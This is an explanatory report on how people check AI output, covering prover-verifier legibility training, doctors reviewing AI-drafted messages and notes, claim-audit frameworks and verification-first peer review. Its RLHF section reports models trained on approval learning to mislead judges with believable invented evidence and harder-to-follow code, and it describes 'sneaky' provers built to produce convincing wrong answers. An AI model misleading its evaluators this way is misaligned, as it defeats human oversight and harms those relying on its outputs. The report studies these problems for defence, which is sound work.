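In a second theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. This does not mean that making a solution readable must reduce its accuracy, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working. Suppose that people who write a certain piece of working go on to give the wrong one of two answers 10% of the time. A model that writes the same working but gives the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time has a drift of 0.37. If it gives the wrong answer once in a million times, the drift is 1.06. The drift keeps growing as errors become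 rarer, even though the working is equally readable in each case.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, human-like working would lead to a wrong answer, so a model that kept such working and still answered correctly would have changed what the words mean. This argument is reasonable for the text in which a model does its thinking, but it doesn't rule out pairing a solver whose working is unreadable with a translator that explains the answer well. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

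### Training on human approval

The most familiar way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and training makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. If the raters miss certain errors, training can reward the model for making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had access to the story and three minutes to judge each question. In the other, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

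For the story task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
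|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the additional approvals were mistaken. With the first reward, the judges' verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The judges put in no less effort after training. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and they spent slightly longer on programs than before.

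The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions, so the judges relied more on their own tests. Some incorrect programs passed every test a judge wrote.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* raises serious doubts about how far these results apply to ordinary training. It reports that the story-task reward models never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The critics repeated the training for the general-preference reward with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was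 exploiting the reward. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The original set-up had also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts.

The critics did not repeat the human study. Its result still stands for the models Wen and colleagues trained, whose wrong outputs fooled people more often. But it is now unclear whether a well-run training process would produce such models. Wen's team responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't check long texts either. The critics replied in ICLR Blogposts that Wen's paper never mentioned this choice, but they accepted that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

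### Approval compared with a deceptive rival

In approval training, a wrong answer that fools the judge gets the same reward as a right answer the judge rates equally highly, so the model learns to produce more of both. The prover-verifier game instead uses wrong answers that fool the verifier as labelled examples of what the next verifier should reject, and the helpful prover loses reward when its wrong answers are convincing. Both protections depend on knowing the right answers during training.

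Kirchner and colleagues also tested an intermediate method. The prover had no roles and its reward was the verifier's score, but they retrained the verifier on labelled solutions after each round.

| Training method | What earns a reward | Does the checker learn from answers that fooled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | A right answer | There is no checker |
| Human approval | A high score from the reward model | No |
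| Repeated approval | A high score from the verifier | Yes |
| Prover-verifier game | A high score and a right answer, or a wrong one in the sneaky role | Yes |

Repeated approval made verifiers harder to fool in some tests, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds in the flawed pilot with ten judges. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that retraining the checker isn't enough by itself. Nobody has run a human study large enough to separate the effect of retraining from that of the sneaky role.

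Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these models' wrong outputs misled people far less often than those of the approval-trained models. This is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training only for correctness damages legibility, because they compared that training with the starting model, not with approval training. Rewarding correctness does not encourage a model to mislead people or to write clearly.

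### Can a small model stand in for a person?

The case for the game depends on people being able to check whatever a small model can check. The main human study supports this for accidental mistakes in grade-school mathematics, with one size of verifier and readers in a hurry. The failures with very small and very large verifiers show that this doesn't hold for every verifier, and only a test on people can show which size works.

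A small verifier and a person also make different mistakes. In round 3, one problem required the number of days from 1 November to 28 February. A sneaky solution stated that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14, and the verifier scored it highly. Most people would reject it at once, so this mismatch is harmless. Errors that both the verifier and the person miss are dangerous because training cannot remove them, and the study did not measure how common they are.

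In training, Kirchner and colleagues labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, but they asked human judges whether the whole solution was valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), even models trained only on valid working wrote invalid working for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest grade-school problems. A verifier that learns from final answers may therefore learn to accept bad arguments. One solution in the human study has the right total weight for a container of animals, 260 pounds, but includes the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad". Kirchner and colleagues had told the judges to be lenient about language, so the judges had to decide whether this was a slip of wording or a faulty step.

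What people find readable also differs from what helps a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate several kinds of working, including raw text from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The raters found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than the raw text. This favours using a translator over showing readers the solver's own working, but the ratings don't measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

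Outside school mathematics, the evidence comes almost entirely from models checking other models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extended the game to code. Its verifier, GPT-4o-mini, exchanged messages with a stronger model before deciding whether a Python program met its description. Half of the programs contained a small planted bug. The best versions improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. However, a different training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the exchange may explain only part of the improvement.

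Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) covered a wider range of subjects in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave weak models the opening part of a solution by one of 12 stronger models and measured how often the weak models could finish it correctly. More accurate models tended to write less helpful working, but the correlation was only −0.39, so high accuracy doesn't always make working hard to follow. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

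Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were correct. In competition mathematics, when a model's working was more helpful, a larger share of the checker's rejections were justified (a correlation of about 0.9), and the checker also caught more errors. In law-school logic puzzles with planted errors, helpful working reduced false alarms but did not help the checker find more errors. In graduate-level science, helpful working made no difference once they controlled for solution length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a calculation from the text, but can't recheck a scientific fact it doesn't know.

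This is a serious problem for using a small model to represent an expert reader. A chemist might reject a solution because of a statement that the small model can't recognise as false. Training against that model could then reward clear prose that contains false claims. The expert would catch some of them, but a less knowledgeable reader might not. A verifier that could look up facts might do better.

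The game also needs a large supply of problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on such problems might carry over to others, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. A translator could help with the AI-written mathematics papers that readers find incomprehensible, where a formal proof can sometimes supply the missing label. A business report or a letter to a patient usually has no single right answer, so people would have to label the training examples, and the verifier would learn to accept any errors they missed.

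## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages and notes

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients rely on a doctor to read each draft before it goes out. In recent experiments, doctors often missed serious errors in fluent drafts, despite having years of training and being responsible for what they send.

Most of these drafts answer messages that patients send through an online portal. Primary care doctors receive almost 50 such messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use AI to help with them.

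### Four flawed drafts out of 18

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor read 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, then edited and "sent" the replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typing error in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

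The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, 66.6% of the four flawed AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four others must have edited the text and left the error in. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how well a doctor checked. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of AI-written clinic notes in which doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. A doctor may leave a note untouched after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or edit it heavily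 and still miss a wrong dose.

In the survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might be even less vigilant in practice, where problems may be rarer. In their study, 22% of the drafts contained errors, but in an earlier study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 7% of AI replies were judged unsafe to send unedited. If doctors caught a third of those unsafe replies, about 47 in every 1,000 drafts would reach patients with a dangerous error.

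All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. Biro and Ratwani think that seeing a plausible answer makes other diagnoses harder to consider, but testing this would require a second group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch.

### Training and experience

Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according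 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores average all six cases, including three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

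Part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Such courses may well be worthwhile for other reasons. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes another trial in which AI-literacy training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

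Medical experience also helps, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
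|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had the necessary knowledge and could see the mammogram, but they rated fewer than half of these images correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation with 20 trainees, also found that more training was strongly protective, though the group was too small to measure the effect precisely.

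### Errors in AI-written notes

Doctors also review notes from *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the entry for the patient's record. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three* (2026). They used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors and a panel of other AI reviews to reject doubtful findings. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. One clinician upheld 20 of the 21 surviving errors they reviewed, and another upheld all 12 they reviewed. The error rate depends heavily on the panel's standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced the panel's strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

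Some of the errors could harm a patient. In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

Omissions are also common. Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which two AI scribes drafted 44 notes containing 127 errors. Omissions were the most common error, and doctors took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of 100 AI-written clinical summaries, of which 25 had omissions and two had invented content.

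Missing information is harder to detect than invented information, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. But the doctors in the 2025 messaging experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of the time, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. That experiment had only four errors, too few to settle the question.

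Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to catch because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, whereas a modern AI scribe's mistakes read like ordinary medical prose.

### Links to the recording and checks against the chart

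Some scribes link each sentence of a note to the part of the conversation it came from, so the doctor can click on a sentence to read or hear the original words. For the paracetamol error, the link would lead to the doctor saying "that's the full dose". A sentence reporting an invented examination would have no passage to link to, or would link to the patient describing symptoms. But links only help if the doctor follows them, and if the note omits an allergy, there is no sentence to click on. In the SymGen experiment, exact links saved readers time but did not help them find more errors.

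Automatic checking can cover every sentence of a draft. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a draft into separate statements, searches the patient's chart for the facts most relevant to each, and uses an AI model to judge whether those facts support it. One AI-written hospital summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The system found nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason, and marked the statement as unsupported.

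Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. For sentences in AI-written summaries, the best version of VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time. Fox and colleagues report in *One note in three* that a later evaluation put the figure at 93.2% for statements in hospital summaries.

When most statements are correct, agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even if errors are missed. In the summary with the intubation error, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 statements as supported. The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. For short statements from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, their agreement was 34%, about what it would be if one clinician had disagreed with the other two every time.

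VeriFact also treats the chart as true, so it can approve a statement that repeats a mistake in the chart. It doesn't look for omissions. To test whether AI checkers can find omissions, Fox and colleagues planted single errors in clinical notes and had eight checker designs score each flawed note and its correct version. The designs gave the flawed note the lower score for 79% to 94% of added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

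The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One such system flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. If 15.4% of notes have an omission, the rate Fox and colleagues found in their audit of the three scribes, then for every 1,000 notes the cheaper version would correctly flag about 57, wrongly flag about 52, and miss 97 with omissions.

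The more expensive system names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. This should make a flag quick to check, since the doctor only has to look for that allergy in the note. But a note without a flag may still be incomplete, and a doctor reassured by the lack of a flag could check less.

These results measure how well the tools find errors, but a tool can find errors without helping the doctor who uses it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related device in a trial with doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the verdicts of three other AI models. These doctors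 scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is encouraging, but the score is not an error detection rate. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The planted errors may have been unusually easy for other models to spot, and if several models make the same mistake, the light could still be green.

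### Knowledge, records and time

A reviewer can check a draft only if they know enough to recognise an error, have the records to test it, and have enough time to do so. Some errors look wrong only to a specialist. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably follow treatment and should return after three months. Six months is reasonable for many other patients, so a doctor without specialist knowledge would have no reason to object.

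Other errors are invisible without the records, even to an expert. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary gave the wrong reason for an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine. It attributed the increase to the patient's condition getting worse, which is a common reason, and only the full record showed that the doctor had increased the dose because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Sometimes a reviewer can catch an error only from memory. If the note of a telephone call describes an examination, the doctor who has just made the call knows that it never happened, but a colleague who reads the note a month later does not.

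Suppose an AI system drafts this reply to a woman with glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye can damage the optic nerve:

> The pressure in your eyes was 16 yesterday, which is within the normal range. Please keep using your drops, and we will see you again in six months.

The reading of 16 is correct and within the usual range of about 10 to 21. But this patient has already lost some vision at a pressure of 15, so her specialist has set a target of 12 or below. She needs a change of treatment and an earlier appointment.

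| Reviewer | With the chart open | Without the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma specialist | Compares 16 with the target of 12 and rejects the draft | Knows that the target matters but can't look it up |
| Covering doctor from another specialty | Could find the target but may not know to look for it | Sees a normal reading and a routine appointment |

A line above the draft reading "Yesterday's pressure: 16. Target in the clinic letter of 3 March: 12 or below" would let any doctor see the mismatch in a few seconds. A link from "16" to the test result would not help the covering doctor, because the number is right. The added line supplies both the missing record and the knowledge that the record matters. For the same reason, lay reviewers in the CSIRO experiment could catch many errors when the article contained everything they needed.

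Time limits even well-informed reviewers. The doctors in the 44-person trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At that rate, 50 portal messages would take more than ten hours. Checking a draft statement by statement is also slow. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the VeriFact data, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement, so a 30-statement summary would take over an hour. People are also more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

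The drafts may not free enough time for careful checking. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff in a New York health system used only 19.4% of them, though the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026) reports that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. The researchers estimated this from how closely the AI's replies matched what doctors would write, which measures time only indirectly.

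### Testing the people who will review

To learn whether its reviewers catch errors, a hospital has to test them, including covering doctors, on the kind of drafts they will receive. Timed judgements of school mathematics don't show this, nor does a specialist's opinion of a draft's readability. The hospital should plant errors like those found in real drafts, such as wrong doses and missing warnings, and a second clinician should confirm that the available records are enough to reveal each one. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends a realistic test platform separate from the live system, so that no flawed message can reach a patient.

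The doctors should have their usual records and workload. They should know that some drafts may contain planted errors, but not how many or which ones. The share of flawed drafts should be close to the real one, because people may look harder when errors are frequent. A realistic share makes the test longer. If 7% of drafts are flawed, 20 doctors would each have to review about 72 drafts to get 100 chances in total to catch an error, compared with about 23 at the rate in the 2025 messaging experiment. With 100 chances, a detection rate of about one-third would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, or more if some doctors are much better than others at catching errors.

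The hospital should judge the message the doctor sends, since an edited draft can still contain the planted error. It should also count correct statements that doctors changed for the worse, and record how long each message takes. A comparison group should write replies without AI, to show whether the drafts add errors or merely fail to prevent them.

Testing reviewers under different conditions can show what they need to catch more errors. If covering doctors catch far more errors when the relevant records appear beside the draft, the hospital should display them there. If only specialists catch certain errors even with the records displayed, the hospital should send those messages to specialists or add a warning that explains the risk. If detection improves mainly when doctors have longer to read, the hospital has to give them more time, even if the drafts then save less time overall.

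## Auditing a whole research report, and redesigning three products for review

A research report can contain theorems, calculations, statistical tests and facts from other papers, and each needs a different kind of check. Even if every check passes, the reviewer still has to work out which statements the checks cover. Some researchers and product designers have therefore tried to organise the whole output around its review.

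### The Óbuda framework

In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues published a framework for checking AI-produced research. It builds on their distinction between the author's claim, the artefact that runs and the tool's verdict.

The researcher first states the claims and decides what would count as confirming them, and the AI produces the result. For a paper that already exists, the process starts from its published claims. The AI then checks the claims with several tools, under three rules:

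- It freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that it can't later swap a claim for an easier one.
- It writes the code for each tool from that list and never translates another tool's code, because a translation would copy any misreading.
- It reads each piece of code back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compares the sentence with the claim.

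Next, an auditor, which may also be an AI, looks for gaps between each claim and its checks. It sees only the claims, the source and the finished code, so it can't treat the reasoning behind the code as evidence. A person must approve any added assumption, loosened tolerance or repair to the author's argument. Eigner and colleagues based these rules partly on the Navier-Stokes mistranslations.

The auditor also changes one condition at a time and reruns the check. Suppose the claim is that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. If the auditor replaces 6 with 12, the check should fail, because n = 2 gives 6. But a check that covered only odd numbers by mistake would still pass, because n³ − n is a multiple of 24 whenever n is odd. The auditor would then know that the check wasn't testing the claim. A check that fails when it should may still have other faults.

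Each claim then receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The auditor found no difference between the claim and what the check tested |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps |
| Undecided | The auditor can't tell whether the check is faithful, perhaps because the claim is ambiguous |
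| Statement changed | The check establishes something other than the claim |

If several verdicts apply, the claim gets the one furthest down the table. A changed statement ranks worst because a reader would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

A person makes decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims and say how to read any wording that matters. After the tools have run, they review how the AI interpreted ambiguous claims. After the audit, they decide whether to try again, accept each mismatch with a label, change the claim or stop. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts. A separate "dialog report" records which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share, because nobody can sensibly weigh one conceptual correction against thousands of lines of code.

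The wording of the results has to match the evidence. The AI may write "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate. It has to write "checked on examples" if a tool tested only particular cases, and "numerically supported" for evidence from rounded computer arithmetic. A reader can then tell what kind of evidence a claim has without opening the code.

Eigner and colleagues also built a statistics version that runs the same analysis in Python and R and compares the results number by number. It labels claims "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", never "proved". Matching results are good evidence that the calculation is right, but not that the analysis plan is right, so a reviewer still has to examine the assumptions the conclusions depend on.

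### One ambiguous claim, two answers

Eigner and colleagues ran the mathematical version on two short claims. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and the second was that the maximum of f(x) = xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37.

The AI split the second claim in two because its truth depends on whether 0.37 is exact or rounded. The largest value of f would be 37/100 on the exact reading, and at least 0.365 but less than 0.375 on the rounded one. The slope of f is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is positive below x = 1 and negative above it, so the largest value is f(1) = 1/e, or about 0.3679. The exact reading is false and the rounded one is true.

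| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step unchecked | Proved |
| Largest value is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| Largest value rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

MATLAB could not prove the divisibility claim directly. The AI's code then wrote n as 6k + r, where r is the remainder after dividing by 6, which gives

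n³ − n = 216k³ + 108rk² + (18r² − 6)k + (r³ − r).

The number 6 divides each coefficient of k, and the last term is 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 or 120 for the six possible remainders. This argument covers every n, but MATLAB checked only the coefficients, and the reduction to six remainders was in a code comment. Translating the code back into a sentence revealed this. For the other claim, MATLAB found the value 1/e at x = 1 but could not prove that f is never larger, so both readings stayed inconclusive.

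The three tools together took 91 seconds, and the author would then only have to say which reading was meant. But this was a demonstration, and Eigner and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers do better with the framework, how many errors it catches or how much of a person's time it takes. They also did not run the audit or the dialog report on the example. The same AI wrote the code for all three tools and read it back, so it could have misread a claim in the same way three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a person.

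They also suggest that people concentrate on claims with more than one reading, an incomplete read-back, or an inconclusive or refuted result. Under that rule, everything in the example needs a person's attention, including the divisibility claim that all three tools proved. The example is small and deliberately ambiguous, so we can't use it to predict how much reading the rule would save on ordinary papers.

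### Three products, before and after

Husain's redesigns, published in June 2026, start from how an expert would check the output. Husain had advised the products' founders or teams, and illustrates the changes with sketches that use invented data.

The first product is the data assistant that reported only that a company's net revenue was $4.21 million. The redesigned reply also names the colleague's analysis that the assistant adapted, defines net revenue, and lists the inputs the assistant couldn't verify. An accompanying notebook contains a breakdown by region and the queries, which an analyst can rerun. The principle is to supply what a data scientist would look for: a trusted figure for comparison, an exact definition and a list of open problems.

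In the sketch, returns for the quarter haven't loaded yet, so the $0.7 million deducted for them is an estimate. Also, 183 customers, who account for $61,540 in revenue, appear in the billing records but not in the customer database. The reply lists these two problems without ranking them. A 10% error in the returns estimate would change the answer by $70,000, more than all the revenue from the unmatched customers. If the reply ranked the problems by their possible effect, the reader would know to check the returns first.

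A second tool wrote physical education lessons from scratch, so the teacher had to judge the whole plan. The redesigned tool starts from a plan that 14 schools already use and marks its changes. It shortens the warm-up to fit a 45-minute class and cuts the activity from four stations and eight balls to three stations and six balls to match the teacher's equipment. The teacher can accept or reject these two edits to a plan that other teachers trust.

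This saves reading only if the unmarked parts also suit the class. In Husain's sketch, the revised plan still calls for three station markers that are not on the teacher's equipment list. Neither edit mentions them, so a teacher who read only the edits could miss the problem. The tool could catch it with a simple derived check that compares the plan's equipment with the teacher's list.

The third product wrote long medical reports on injured workers, such as a 52-page report based on 18 records. The new version first shows the doctor 24 findings, each with a link to the page it came from. One finding is that two doctors recorded opposite results for the same leg test. Another is that the patient had strained the same part of the back in 2019, which bears on whether the accident at work caused the injury. The program writes the report only after the doctor has included, dismissed or annotated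 each finding.

Here the doctor checks small pieces before the program combines them into a report. This would help most with contradictions, which are easy to miss in a fluent report. But the program could still overlook an important record, or distort a confirmed finding when it writes the final text, so the doctor can't skip the report.

Husain also recommends showing the most useful details first and hiding the rest behind a click, so that sources don't overwhelm the user. Hiding more by default as users come to trust the product is risky, because trust may not match accuracy, as the experiment with students and unreliable assistants showed. The product's measured error rate would be a better guide to what it can safely hide.

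Husain's article, a practitioner's report, gives good reasons for the designs but doesn't measure checking time or missed errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, provides some figures for related features. If a tool doesn't indicate its confidence, the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything and must review 100% of its output. Requiring citations and stated confidence reduced the share needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error limit. These figures don't measure how well people check the output they do review.

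### Verification-first peer review

Peer reviewers face the same problem with whole papers, and AI has made papers much easier to write. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should help reviewers test claims instead of imitating their reviews or predicting their scores.

Suppose a paper reports a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An AI trained to imitate reviews might praise the paper's novelty and complain about a missing citation. You et al. want the AI to rerun the experiment with different random settings to see whether the gain persists. They also propose maps linking each main claim to its evidence, quick tests for common faults in code and data, and harder tests of whether a result survives changed conditions. A conference could use AI to screen papers for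 claims that reviewers can test, have experts focus on the papers that pass, and audit a random sample of accepted papers.

The argument is based on a simple model. Let R be the number of claims submitted, C the hours a decisive check takes and B the reviewing hours available. Reviewers can check a share q = B/(RC) of the claims, up to 1. With 1,000 claims, ten hours per check and 5,000 hours of reviewing time, q is one half. If AI doubles the number of claims, q falls to one quarter, and halving the time per check brings it back to one half.

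Reviewers judge the remaining claims by appearances, with some error. Let r be the variance of those errors divided by the variance in the claims' true quality. You and colleagues derive a correlation between scores and true quality of

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r).

With r = 4, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.55 when q falls from one half to one quarter. However, the formula treats every paper's score as a blend of a checked and an unchecked score. If reviewers fully check some papers and don't check others, as the model's description implies, (1 − q)² should be (1 − q), and the correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.50. Either way, fewer checks weaken the correlation between a paper's score and its quality.

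Fewer checks also change what authors gain from careful work. In the model, authors divide their effort between making a result true and making it look good. As checks become rarer, authors gain more from improving appearance, and beyond a certain point an author who cares only about the score puts no effort into truth. Real authors have other motives, so they may not all respond to this incentive.

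You and colleagues answer three objections:

- Human reviews may be the best available target, because nobody knows the truth when a paper arrives. You and colleagues reply that scores come from an overstretched process, and an AI trained to match them will learn its blind spots too.
- Conferences could keep AI out of reviewing altogether, given the risks to confidentiality and fairness. The reply is that human reviewing time can't keep up with AI-assisted submissions.
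- The main problem may be bias and inconsistency, not too little checking. They answer that decisive evidence leaves less room for bias.

The first reply is convincing. The second shows that conferences need to act, but they could also restrict submissions. You et al. worry that higher barriers would protect established researchers and keep out risky ideas, which is a reasonable concern but doesn't make AI the only option. The third reply is plausible for results that a computer can rerun, but weaker for judgements about which questions matter.

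Records kept during the research can make these checks easier. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. The system's own developers audited its claims and those of three other systems. By their counts, the records were too incomplete to settle 26 of 362 checks for their system, compared with 172 of 344 for the other three combined. Confirmed mismatches were much rarer, with 3 for their system and 14 for the others, so the main benefit was that more claims could be checked. The audit did not test whether peer reviewers reach better decisions with such records.

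### Safety cases and reasoning transparency

Safety engineers have long had to persuade reviewers who can't repeat their work. In nuclear power, rail and other industries, the developer of a system often has to provide a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the structure now known as *claims-arguments-evidence*. The developer makes claims about the system, supplies evidence, and gives the arguments that connect the two, including their assumptions. A claim can rest on smaller claims. For example, the claim that a system responds in time might rest on claims that its hardware and software each meet a time limit, with evidence for each.

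The claim-evidence maps that You and colleagues propose have much the same structure. Eigner and colleagues add a step that a safety case can easily lack. They reread each piece of evidence and ask whether it tests the claim as worded. Bishop and Bloomfield's other main recommendation resembles Husain's. They warn against adding a safety case after the system is finished, and advise engineers to choose simple designs and proven components because these are easier to assess.

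A safety case can also become a substitute for safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had declared the aircraft safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts the official inquiry's finding that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The inquiry also found that outside contractors had written it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and that officials had signed it off during a slide presentation.

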